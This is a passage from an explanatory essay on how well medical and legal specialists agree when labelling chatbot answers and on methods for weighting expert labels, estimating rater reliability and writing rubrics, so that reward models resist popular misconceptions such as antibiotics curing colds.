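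The researchers then split the variation in the verdicts by source. Only 2.4% came from some physicians being more lenient than others, and 15.8% came from some criteria being easier to meet. The remaining 81.8% came from neither. Unlike the three psychiatrists, these physicians differed little in how strict they were overall, so replacing one with another would change the average verdict very little.

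The 81.8% must include real differences in quality that the physicians agreed about, as well as their disagreements, because Borgohain and Mariathas's calculation has no separate term for the quality of each answer. They come close to treating the whole figure as disagreement, since they attribute it to two kinds of noise. A physician may react to a particular answer in an unusual but stable way, or may give a different verdict on a different day. Their other figures allow a rough estimate of how much was agreement. If two physicians disagree on 22% of cases, disagreement accounts for about 60% of all the variation in verdicts, which leaves more than 20 of the 81.8 points for differences on which they agreed.

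The data can't explain the disagreement much further, because 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. When those two disagree, nobody can tell whether one made a mistake or the whole profession is divided. No physician graded the same case twice, so the researchers also couldn't separate stable opinions from passing ones. Some of the apparent disagreement between physicians may come from individual physicians being inconsistent. The researchers cite a study in which pathologists reassessed borderline breast biopsies and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

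Unclear questions were the one cause of disagreement that stood out. Physicians split in 28.0% of cases where the user's question was ambiguous or left out something important, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain. Perhaps two physicians who read a vague question about a cough imagine different patients. A developer could therefore get somewhat more consistent labels by giving raters fuller questions, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

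### Agreement and luck

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports agreement figures that look much better than the psychiatrists'. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with the work. The psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed over 1,800 answers about serious mental health situations. Experts agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, which OpenAI called fair.

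These percentages include agreement by chance, which depends on the share of answers experts called undesirable. OpenAI's post doesn't give that share. If it was half, two experts judging at random would agree 50% of the time, and OpenAI's figures would be 0.42 to 0.54 after correcting for chance. If it was a fifth, random agreement would be 68%, and the corrected figures would be 0.09 to 0.28, about as low as the three psychiatrists' ICCs. For HealthBench, where physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, the same correction gives about 0.37.

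OpenAI still got a usable result from experts who often disagreed. The experts found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the topic, with more than 500 answers in each comparison. Individual disagreements mostly average out over that many answers, but an error the experts shared would not.

### Narrower questions

Specialists agree much more when someone tells them exactly what to look for. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested this on suicide risk, one of the topics that most divided the three psychiatrists. Six mental health clinicians judged 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, with three clinicians for each conversation. Their form named specific chatbot behaviours, such as asking a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts when one was needed. Agreement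 was 0.77 on a scale corrected for chance. All three clinicians agreed on 74.7% of the 450 verdicts, and all three gave different verdicts on only one.

The form only partly explains this agreement. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and the researchers trained them beforehand and gave them feedback between batches. Some of the agreement was also automatic, because a clinician who saw no sign of risk in a conversation had to mark the other four parts of the form "not relevant".

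The form also settled in advance whether a chatbot should remind users that it is an AI, the question that had divided the psychiatrists. It counts failure to do so as a minor fault, so clinicians who follow it will agree on that point whatever they think privately. Jafari and colleagues object that agreement after long training of this kind measures conformity instead of independent professional judgement. They are right if the aim is to find out what psychiatrists think. A developer that mainly needs consistent labels might accept the conformity, provided it is open about whose standard it chose.

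Specialists also seem to agree fairly well when they judge only whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether five models had answered clinical questions correctly. They agreed 84% of the time, or 0.61 after correcting for chance. The same physicians hardly agreed about how difficult the questions were (0.21 after the same correction). Some of the models were small and usually wrong, so the physicians had many clear errors to agree about. The three psychiatrists' low agreement on correctness may therefore have as much to do with the answers they judged as with psychiatry.

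*Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that chatbots recommend, shows how much agreement can depend on the wording of the task. Two coders reading the same answers agreed at 0.84 on whether an answer advised against a treatment, but at only 0.61 when choosing among four possible stances. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues (2024) gave twelve physicians multiple-choice questions about ethical dilemmas that were designed to have no clear answer. The physicians agreed 55.9% of the time.

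| Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Three psychiatrists (Jafari and colleagues) | Eight qualities of an answer, from 1 to 5 | 0.09 to 0.30 |
| 186 physicians (Borgohain and Mariathas) | Whether an answer met a criterion | 77.5% of cases, or about 0.37 |
| Mental health experts (OpenAI) | Whether an answer was desirable | 71 to 77% |
| Six mental health clinicians (Bentley and colleagues) | Specific safe and unsafe behaviours | 0.77 |
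| Ten physicians (*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*) | Whether an answer was correct | 84%, or 0.61 |
| Twelve physicians (Soffer and colleagues) | Ambiguous ethical questions | 55.9% |

The decimals come from several different statistics, so small differences between rows mean nothing. Comparable studies of lawyers are hard to find.

### What clinicians reward

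Specialists could agree with one another and still choose answers for the wrong reasons. On the MedArena website, clinicians enter their own questions, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,571 of these preferences. They report in their summary that clinicians cited depth and clarity more often than accuracy when explaining their choices.

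That finding is weaker than it sounds. Clinicians gave a reason for only 153 of the votes. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, and accuracy came second at about a fifth, ahead of clarity. A clinician who finds both answers accurate will naturally give some other reason. Depth isn't purely a matter of style either, since one clinician preferred an answer for covering what to do if the patient had psoriasis.

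Some clinicians clearly checked the facts. One, looking at a microscope image, explained that the first model had correctly identified a sign of Alzheimer's disease and that the second had described something that wasn't there. Another rejected both answers about an image, one of which had mistaken brain tissue for liver. But half of the votes took less than 55 seconds, and many of the questions were ones a clinician might ask because they didn't know the answer, such as how common selenium deficiency is. A clinician in that position can't easily judge the reply, much like a lay rater. Answers with more bold text also tended to win. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may prefer some answers that are persuasive but wrong.

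MOOVE, a platform run by researchers at EPFL in Lausanne, allows a closer look because clinicians there also score both answers on separate criteria, from −2 to +2. A negative score means that the answer could mislead or harm. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians and concluded that preference is a poor guide to safety. The most popular model, GPT-OSS 120B, received a negative score for harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.3 70B had one of the lowest rates, 6.8%, but was the second least popular of the twelve models ranked. Across all twelve, the paper's main table implies a correlation of about −0.06 between popularity and harmlessness failures, which is practically none. (One of its charts gives −0.61, which doesn't fit the table.)

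An earlier workshop paper by Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, reached the same conclusion from 18,685 choices. It used the same platform, so it is not independent confirmation.

Comparing models in this way doesn't show that clinicians choose dangerous answers, because the models answered different questions. Those that could read images had to interpret electrocardiograms, for example, and 86.9% of those readings failed on accuracy. Individual choices are better evidence and look much more reassuring. In 5,168 comparisons, clinicians chose the answer they had themselves scored as less accurate only 2.1% of the time, and the one they had scored as less harmless 4.0% of the time. Most of the other choices favoured the better-scored answer, and the rest were ties. When a clinician scored the two answers differently for accuracy, they chose the higher-scored one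 about 97% of the time. For harmlessness, the figure was about 93%.

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that the preferred answer was no more accurate than the other in 39% of choices and no more harmless in 46%, so a model could learn nothing about safety from those choices. But choosing the clearer of two equally accurate answers is sensible, and a model trained on such choices should become clearer without becoming less accurate. The researchers also found that length, clarity and completeness together predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. They call these three surface features, which seems wrong for completeness, because an answer about headaches that leaves out the warning signs of a stroke is unsafe.

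The more serious problem is that the same clinician scored the answers and chose between them. A clinician who overlooks a wrong dose will score the answer high for accuracy and then choose it. One who likes an answer may score it generously on everything. The MOOVE figures therefore show that clinicians rarely choose against their own medical judgement, but they don't measure how often that judgement is wrong.

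### Professionals' own prejudices

Doctors can also share the public's prejudices. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Stigmatizing Attitudes Towards Mental Disorders Among Non-Mental Health Professionals*, surveyed 1,123 physicians and surgeons, none of them psychiatrists, at six general hospitals in Hunan, China. Of the 377 who read a description of someone with schizophrenia, 84.4% agreed that people with this problem are dangerous, and 81.4% were unwilling to have the person marry into their family. In the 2011 Australian survey, 36.8% of the public agreed that they are dangerous. The countries and dates differ too much for a fair comparison, but medical training had clearly not removed the belief. More than three quarters of the doctors in Hunan said they usually learned about mental health from newspapers.

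A surgeon is therefore a lay rater on schizophrenia. Psychiatrists seem to do better. *Schizophrenia spectrum stigma in healthcare* (Kruse and Dodell-Feder, 2025) reviewed 44 studies from 21 countries and found stigma in every health profession, but less among mental health specialists than generalists. Professionals with more experience and more personal contact with patients also tended to show less stigma.

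The psychiatrists' record is still mixed. In a Brazilian study in the review, more than half of the psychiatrists asked about schizophrenia had high stigma scores. In a Canadian one, psychiatrists and trainees wanted more distance from a person with schizophrenia than from one with diabetes. *Cross-cultural analysis of the stigmatising attitudes of psychiatrists across Europe* surveyed 4,245 psychiatrists in 32 countries and reported more favourable results, with stigma scores less than half of the maximum. But half of the maximum isn't a natural boundary between tolerance and prejudice, and the scores may be low partly because psychiatrists know which answers sound better.

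*General and Case-Specific Approval of Coercion in Psychiatry in the Public Opinion* cites a study in which psychiatrists showed less stigma than medical students and other doctors on everything except coercion. That exception would matter for the woman in England who asks whether to have her brother taken to hospital against his will. Psychiatrists may accept force more readily because they know what untreated psychosis can do, or because they mostly meet patients when they are most ill and so overestimate the danger. A psychiatrist's label on a chatbot's answer wouldn't show which of these reasons was behind it.

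None of the professionals in these surveys rated chatbot answers. Psychiatrists would probably rate an answer that advises wariness about a tenant with schizophrenia lower than general physicians would, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Would specialists at least reject a plain misconception?

Defenders of specialist raters can reasonably argue that the raters' disagreements on other matters may do little harm if the aim is only to keep popular myths out of a model. Two psychiatrists can disagree about whether a chatbot should keep saying that it is an AI, and both will still reject an answer saying that schizophrenia means having several personalities. Physicians who disagree about tone should likewise agree that antibiotics don't cure colds.

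Specialists can have low agreement scores even when they agree perfectly about which answers contain myths. Two doctors might always reject an answer containing a myth, and each also reject one in ten of the other answers for reasons of taste that they don't share. If 2 answers out of 100 contain a myth, the doctors' agreement, corrected for chance, is only 0.15. If 50 out of 100 contain one, it is 0.82. The score changes only because the mix of answers does.

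The published results don't let anyone check the reply directly. Jafari and colleagues collected marks for correctness, but the answers came from recent models and probably contained few plain falsehoods. HealthBench's graders judged matters such as whether an answer referred an emergency properly or asked for missing information, which doesn't test for popular myths. Borgohain and Mariathas say that physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers, but their figures support this better for the good answers than for the bad ones. Physicians disagreed in 1.9% of cases involving the best answers and in 38.5% of cases in the lowest group, which included every answer that passed less than half of the time. Mediocre answers may account for most of the disagreements in that group. The pattern is also partly arithmetical, since the researchers measured an answer's quality by how many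 physicians had passed it.

The best indirect support comes from two results, though neither is specific to misconceptions. The German physicians agreed fairly well about correctness when many answers were wrong, and the MOOVE clinicians almost never chose an answer they considered less accurate.

Jafari and colleagues have published their ratings, so someone could check whether the other two psychiatrists agreed each time one marked an answer as clearly incorrect. A better test would hide answers containing known misconceptions among ordinary ones. If specialists rejected all of 60 such answers on different topics, a developer could be about 95% confident that they would let through fewer than one in twenty. Having lay raters judge the same 60 would show how many more the specialists caught.

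This test would work better for the questions about antibiotics and common-law marriage than for the landlord's question about a tenant with schizophrenia. Wary advice to the landlord may contain no false statement, so specialists who know all the facts could still disagree about it. They could also agree on it because they share a prejudice against people with schizophrenia.

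## Giving specialist raters more weight, or the hard questions

Specialists may reliably reject plain misconceptions, even if they disagree about other things, but they cost much more than lay raters, so a developer will have far fewer of them. The developer could mix their labels in with everyone else's, count each specialist label several times, work out from the data which raters to trust, or save the specialists for the questions that need them.

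### How much weight specialists need

The simplest method is to pool all the labels and train one reward model on them. In the example of the woman in Leeds, suppose 70% of lay raters but only 5% of specialists prefer the answer containing the common-law marriage myth. If specialists supply 5% of the labels, about 67% of the pooled labels still favour that answer, and its lead in reward falls only from 0.85 to 0.70.

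The developer could instead multiply each specialist's label by a fixed weight during training. If specialists hold a share s of the total weight, the two answers tie when

0.70 × (1 − s) + 0.05 × s = 0.50

This gives s = 0.20/0.65, or about 31%. Specialists need more than this share of the total weight before the learned reward is higher for the correct answer. If they supply 5% of the labels, each of their labels must count about 8.4 times as much as a lay rater's. The weight they need depends heavily on how common the misconception is.

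| Lay raters preferring the myth | Share of weight specialists need | Weight per specialist label, if they supply 5% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 6% | 1.3 |
| 60% | 18% | 4.2 |
| 70% | 31% | 8.4 |
| 90% | 47% | 16.9 |

These weights only produce a tie. Each specialist label would have to count about 30 times to give the correct answer the 0.85 lead that the myth had.

Large weights also make the data noisier. With 950 lay labels and 50 specialist labels weighted at 8.4, the 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 417 equally weighted ones. The weight also applies to everything the specialists prefer, so if those 50 labels come from two psychiatrists, their personal views on how often a chatbot should say it is an AI also count 8.4 times as much.

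Weighting can't help with questions that no specialist saw. If a dataset contains ten comparisons about cohabitation in England, each with one label, and specialists supply a random 5% of all labels, there is a 60% chance that no specialist judged any of them.

Giving specialists extra weight makes most sense when labels are used as evidence about facts. According to Coyne, that use is a reason to choose raters for their expertise. But if people rate answers because they are entitled to a say, counting a doctor's label 8.4 times is like giving doctors extra votes.

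### Estimating reliability from the labels

A developer that doesn't know which raters to trust can try to estimate how reliable each one is. The standard method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, needs several raters to judge the same items. It starts with a guess at the right answers, usually the majority's. It then estimates how often each rater gave each label to items with a given right answer, and uses those rates to revise the guess, so that reliable raters count for more. It repeats both steps until the results settle.

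A related approach adds a noise parameter for each rater to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(c × (r(A) − r(B)))

A rater with c = 0 chooses at random, and one with a large c nearly always picks the higher-scoring answer. Because c can't be negative, the formula allows for careless raters but not for raters who reliably prefer the worse answer. If most raters choose the myth, the best fit gives the myth the higher score and treats the specialists as careless.

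The Dawid-Skene method fails in a similar way. Suppose seven lay raters and two specialists judge the same 20 comparisons. On ten ordinary comparisons, everyone picks the right answer. On the other ten, which involve popular myths, all seven lay raters choose the myth and both specialists choose the correction.

| | Right answers | Answers matching the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Each lay rater | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
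| Each specialist | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The specialists match the supposed right answers on two-way choices only half the time, so they appear to be guessing at random. The method therefore gives them no weight in the next round, gets the same answers as before, and stops with the lay raters scored as perfect.

The result depends on the starting guess. If the method started from the specialists' answers, it would rate the specialists perfect, treat the lay raters as guessing at random and settle on the right answers. But a developer would start there only if it already knew whom to trust. The labels alone favor the lay raters, because the method assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Under that assumption, seven people who were guessing would almost never agree on all 20 comparisons, so the explanation that fits best is that the seven lay raters know the answers and the two specialists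 are guessing. *Max-MIG* (2019) points out that methods of this family are not robust to correlated mistakes. *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* (2019) looks for experts by how much workers agree with one another, which works if non-experts guess but not if they believe the same myth.

If all 20 comparisons had involved myths, the specialists would have matched the majority on none of them, and the method would have counted their votes in reverse. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) deliberately includes such reversals in training. A label with a weight below one half pushes the model towards the answer the rater rejected. This is useful if a rater has misread the instructions, but it could also turn a lawyer's correct label into support for the myth about common-law marriage.

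Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting raters by how consistent they are with themselves, for instance when they see the same question twice or in different words. This avoids relying on the majority, but a rater who firmly holds a mistaken belief about common-law marriage will also answer very consistently.

### What test items and credentials change

Now suppose the developer already knows the right answers to eight of the 20 comparisons, four of them involving myths. Each lay rater gets four of the eight right, and each specialist gets all eight. If the method starts from those scores, it treats the lay raters' answers as no better than chance and relies on the specialists', so it also gets the other six comparisons involving myths right.

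The test items have to include myths. If all eight had been ordinary questions, everyone would have got full marks and the majority would have kept winning by seven votes to two. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 annotators each judged nine pairs of answers, two of which were tests, and earned a bonus for getting both tests right. Those who did were also more accurate on the other seven. But all the questions had fairly clear answers, so the experiment mainly shows that test items can identify careless raters, and a careful rater with a false belief would still pass.

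Giving each rater one overall score is also unfair to the lay raters, who were right about every ordinary question, and it is risky when specialists rate questions outside their own field. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) analyses two groups of workers, each expert on items that the other knows nothing about. With one reliability score per worker, the Dawid-Skene method did worse than a plain majority vote. Doctors and barristers in the same pool would create much the same problem, so a developer needs separate scores for medicine and law.

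Trusting the specialists' credentials may not be enough to change the result. Suppose the developer assumes that the two specialists are right 95% of the time, but still estimates the lay raters' reliability from the 20 comparisons. The labels still fit best with the lay raters being right. Two such specialists would be very unlikely to make the same ten mistakes, but seven people who were guessing would be even less likely to agree on all 20 comparisons. The developer would have to assume that the specialists were right more than 99% of the time to reverse the result. It is simpler to treat the answers the specialists agree on as correct and score the lay raters against them.

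Prelec and colleagues' method, which asks people to predict how others will vote, can identify a correct minority without an answer key. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method from single answers to rankings, the form in which InstructGPT's labellers gave their judgements.

### Tests on language models

Since 2025 several teams have used estimated reliability to train language models, though none of them tested popular misconceptions. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, calculate a confidence w for each label:

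w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Here η is the rater's estimated reliability, and p is the probability, according to the model in training, that the rater chose the better answer. Training pulls the model towards the chosen answer with weight w and towards the rejected one with weight 1 − w. The estimate of the rater's reliability then moves towards the average confidence in their labels.

At first p is about 0.5, so the model learns from every rater in proportion to their assumed reliability, which Cao and colleagues set at 0.9. If most labels favour a myth, training will start to shift the model towards it. If the model then gives the myth an 80% chance of being the better answer, a lay rater's label for the myth gets a confidence of 97% and a specialist's label for the correction gets 69%, although both raters started with the same reliability. The specialist's estimated reliability falls,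 and their labels count for less in the next round of training. Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence in this way, though they didn't see this in their experiments.

They tested the method on MultiPref, which has ratings from both crowdworkers and domain experts. It raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with GPT-4's. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used the Dawid-Skene method on the same collection and got a smaller gain, from 35.6% to 38.3%. These are tests of general conversation, so the gains may have nothing to do with experts' knowledge.

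In Huang and colleagues' method, the lowest reliability scores went mostly to people who had labelled very few comparisons, and an expensive lawyer could easily be one of them. The method also drops comparisons it judges to be ties, which made up 29% of the data, compared with 12% under simple voting. It gives less weight to comparisons on which raters disagree, but this wouldn't stop a myth that most raters believe. If all nine raters in the example above had equal reliability scores and the method's scaling constant were set to 1, a seven-to-two vote for the myth would still count about 70% as much as a unanimous one.

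*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. Its method estimates how reliable each annotator is while training the language model, by comparing the annotator's labels with the model's predictions. In the hardest simulation, one annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time. One of the tests, PIQA, consists of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks. Each annotator labelled a different set of questions, so if the sets were of equal size, about 63% of the labels were wrong.

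The largest model answered 26% of PIQA's questions correctly when it was trained on these labels with no record of who had given them. With REALM it answered 76% correctly, close to the 78% it reached with true labels. In a version where all three annotators labelled every question, a smaller model scored 65% with REALM, 48% with the raw labels and 35% with the Dawid-Skene method. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that the unreliable majority pulled the Dawid-Skene estimates towards the wrong consensus.

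REALM probably recovered because the model had already learned enough about everyday objects to identify the good annotator. If so, REALM should help most where the model is already accurate, as it probably is about antibiotics and colds, and least where the model has partly learned the myth. Unlike real lay raters, the simulated annotators were wrong about nearly everything. Lay raters are wrong about only a few things, so a single score would make them look reliable. REALM can learn a separate score for each task, but someone has to divide the tasks by subject first.

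REALM also helped with real crowdworkers. With one label per comment, it raised accuracy at spotting personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages from 84.7% to 92.4%. The researchers had deliberately combined the best and worst annotators, which gave the method more to correct. It made almost no difference when the labels came from trained raters of similar quality. REALM works only with a fixed set of possible labels, so it can't be used unchanged to train a chatbot to give free-form answers.

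### Sending hard questions to specialists

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) pointed out in *The Expertise Problem* that a judgement's reliability depends on both who makes it and what it is about. They simulated four teachers, each good at judging a different part of a task, and used their judgements to train programs to balance a pole on a cart and to make a two-legged figure walk. When the most expert teacher judged each comparison, instead of a teacher picked at random, the average final score rose from 396 to 756 for balancing and from 259 to 890 for walking. They did only five runs of each, and the balancing scores varied widely.

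The program knew exactly how expert each teacher was, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman admit isn't possible with real people. They also found that some comparisons fell outside every teacher's expertise. To avoid this, they tried choosing comparisons between similar behaviours, which improved walking slightly but made balancing worse. Questions to a chatbot can have the same problem. A psychiatrist and a lawyer could each judge only part of an answer about detaining the woman's brother in hospital.

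Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, had a program decide when and whom to ask for a judgement. In one simulation, the program recommended conferences to a student and could consult three professors, one who answered at random, one who was barely better and one who was almost always right. Over 20 versions of the problem, it scored higher than programs that gathered opinions for a fixed period and then stopped. When it couldn't choose the professor, it usually failed to find the best conference.

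In a second simulation, the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests, with costs based on $1.20 for a symptom survey, $42 for an antigen test and $62 for a PCR test. The program identified the best vaccine while using few expensive tests. A program that vaccinated people at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more, but did not identify the best vaccine.

All the teachers in these simulations had the same preferences and made only random mistakes, so none could represent a lay rater with a misconception. But Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate a teacher's noise from a pair whose correct order is known, by calculating ln(1/P − 1), where P is how often the teacher picks the worse item. A specialist who picks the myth 5% of the time scores 2.9, and the lay pool that picks it 70% of the time scores −0.85. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one would alert a developer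 to the problem.

For chatbots, the case for sending hard questions to specialists rests mostly on arithmetic. Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons with one label each, including 5,000 hard ones about medicine, psychiatry or law, and can afford 5,000 specialist labels. If the specialists judge a random sample, they see about one in 20 of the hard comparisons, and the myth in the Leeds example keeps its lead of 0.70. If they judge only the hard ones, they can cover all 5,000, and the correct answer leads by 2.9. This costs the same and needs no special weights. The sorting needn't be perfect. If the reward model generalises well within a topic, specialists need to judge only a little over 31% of the comparisons on that topic for the correct answer to win.

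Some developers already match raters to questions. More than 6,400 people contributed to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science and technology questions, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages. Everything else went into a general category, which would presumably include a question about cohabitation. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025) goes further and describes a method for choosing which expert should answer which question within a fixed budget.

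Questions that need a specialist are hard to recognise. A landlord's question about a tenant with schizophrenia looks like a question about letting a room, and may never reach a psychiatrist. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a method that sends experts the cases on which several language models disagree, and records their decisions in a written guide so that each one can settle many later cases. This saves expert time, but experts won't see a myth that every model or lay rater accepts. To catch such myths, a developer would also have to send specialists a random sample of the unanimous cases.

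After an expert labels a sample, the developer has to decide who should label the rest. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a way to test whether a language model or a non-expert agrees more closely with the expert. The sample would need to contain myths for this test too.

### A counselling dataset checked by two psychotherapists

Specialists can also set the standard and leave nearly all the labelling to a machine. For *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) worked with experts in social work and psychiatry to write seven principles for a good counselling reply, including empathy, clarity, avoiding harmful language and supporting the client's autonomy. They collected 26,483 messages from people seeking help, had four models reply to each, and used GPT-4o to score every reply from 1 to 5 on each principle. They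 kept only pairs of replies whose average scores differed by at least one point, which left about 36,700 pairs.

Two psychotherapists then judged 200 of the pairs. They agreed with each other on 174. One agreed with the dataset's labels on 184 and the other on 170. The therapists agreed with each other much more than the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did, but their pairs were easier because the researchers had removed the close ones. Each therapist received $1,500 for all their work on the project, at roughly $60 an hour, so the specialist checking was cheap for a dataset of this size.

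The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the data. With GPT-4o as the judge, the model's replies beat GPT-4o's own 87% of the time, or 77% when both had to be about the same length. The therapists compared 200 pairs of replies and also preferred the trained model's overall. So training on a language model's labels can produce a style that therapists like, at least when therapists help to define it.

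Factual accuracy isn't one of the seven principles, so a warm, clear reply that repeated a misconception about schizophrenia might score well. In one published example, a client feared that relatives were going to kill her and that someone had poisoned a water fountain. She suspected she had more than anxiety. The researchers praise the trained model's reply for its empathy and for inviting her to explore her fears. Neither that reply nor GPT-4o's suggested a medical assessment, though a psychiatrist would probably have wanted one. Zhang and colleagues intend such replies as drafts for a therapist to review, so the omission matters less than it would in a public chatbot. Still, it shows how much the result depends on which principles the specialists choose.

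### Showing lay raters a source or a specialist's note

A cheaper option is to keep the lay raters and let them look things up. WebGPT's raters could consult the cited sources. The guidelines for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, allowed human annotators to use web search and language models while checking preferences. But a rater who feels sure that common-law marriage exists may see no reason to search.

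A family lawyer could reach that rater by writing a short note explaining that English law has no such status, which the developer could show beside every comparison on the subject. If 70 of 100 raters would otherwise prefer the myth, the note would have to change 20 minds to produce a tie, and any more would give the correct answer a majority. At $400 an hour and ten minutes per comparison, having a lawyer label 100 comparisons would cost about $6,700. A note that took an hour to write would cost $400, plus the lay raters' usual pay.

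Nobody seems to have tested whether such notes change raters' choices about popular myths, but naming the source made lawyers' advice more persuasive in Schneiders and colleagues' experiments. Discussion among raters might also help. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* cites an earlier system, MicroTalk, that improved accuracy by having workers argue over contested items. For a popular myth, this would require at least one rater who doubts it.

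A mistake in a note would mislead every rater who read it, and a note that was right for England would be wrong for a user in Colorado. Notes would probably work less well for the landlord's question than for the one from Leeds, because a rater can accept that most people with schizophrenia are not violent and still prefer the answer that advises asking for extra references.

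## Rubrics written by specialists

Even with a lawyer's note beside each answer, a lay rater still makes the choice. Specialists have more influence if they write a rubric in advance, listing what a good answer should and shouldn't contain, and someone else checks each answer against it. A rater who compares two answers gives a single overall verdict, while a rater using a rubric decides narrower questions, such as whether the answer says that antibiotics don't act on viruses. Someone who believes that antibiotics cure colds can still get that question right, because it only requires reading the answer.

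A language model, called an LLM grader, usually checks each answer against the rubric. Training can involve hundreds of thousands of answers, far too many for doctors or lawyers to mark, but they have to write each rubric only once.

### Scoring an answer about a cold

Suppose a doctor writes this rubric for a user who has had a cold for four days and asks whether antibiotics would help.

| Criterion | Points |
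|---|---|
| Says that antibiotics do not act on viruses | +8 |
| Lists warning signs that call for a doctor | +5 |
| Suggests ways to relieve the symptoms | +3 |
| Advises taking leftover antibiotics | −9 |

The grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is

points for all the criteria the answer meets / total positive points available

The positive points here add up to 16. An answer that explains about viruses and suggests rest and fluids, but lists no warning signs, scores 11/16, or about 0.69. A friendly answer that lists warning signs and suggests rest and fluids, but also recommends finishing last winter's leftover pills, scores −1/16. A lay rater who believes that antibiotics cure colds might well prefer the friendly answer. Its friendliness earns no credit under the rubric because no criterion mentions tone.

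The points assigned to each criterion matter as much as the criteria themselves. An answer that does everything else right but recommends leftover pills scores 7/16, while a short, harmless answer that only suggests rest and fluids scores 3/16, so training on this rubric would favour the dangerous answer. The doctor could prevent this by setting the penalty for recommending leftover pills above 13 points, or the developer could fail any answer that recommends them.

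To use the rubric as a reward, the developer has the model write several answers to the same question and the grader score each one. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. This method is called GRPO and is one of those Ali and colleagues compared. The rubric score replaces the reward model's score, so human raters don't need to compare answers.

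### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known set of medical rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar test for Chinese medicine, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some of the conversations were synthetic and others came from people looking for models' weaknesses. The imaginary users include lay people and health workers, so a parent's question about a cold would fit.

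GPT-4.1 does the grading. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. That is a modest standard, because physicians who judged the same answer on the same criterion disagreed in more than a fifth of cases. The Decoder also reports that answers from GPT-4.1 and o3, another OpenAI model, scored higher than answers written by physicians.

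HealthBench Professional, from 2026, tests answers to clinicians' own questions. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), it has 525 cases, each with its own physician-written rubric, and adjusts scores for length because long answers can sway automated graders. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric, according to Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results. OpenAI chose the cases from a pool of 15,079 and deliberately included more of those that were difficult for its recent models.

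The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the results.

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The physicians had unlimited time and internet access. The Decoder points out that OpenAI built the test and then ran its own models on it, although choosing cases that were difficult for its models should, if anything, have lowered their scores.

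The oddest of these results is that physicians earned less than half of the available points on rubrics written by other physicians. The physicians answering didn't know what the rubrics would reward, and a doctor writing to a colleague leaves out what the colleague already knows, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between 43.7 and 59.0 reflects better medicine rather than fuller coverage. Before ChatGPT for Clinicians was released, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of its answers safe and accurate. Those conversations were probably easier than the test cases, but the figure suggests that a model can lose many rubric points without saying anything false.

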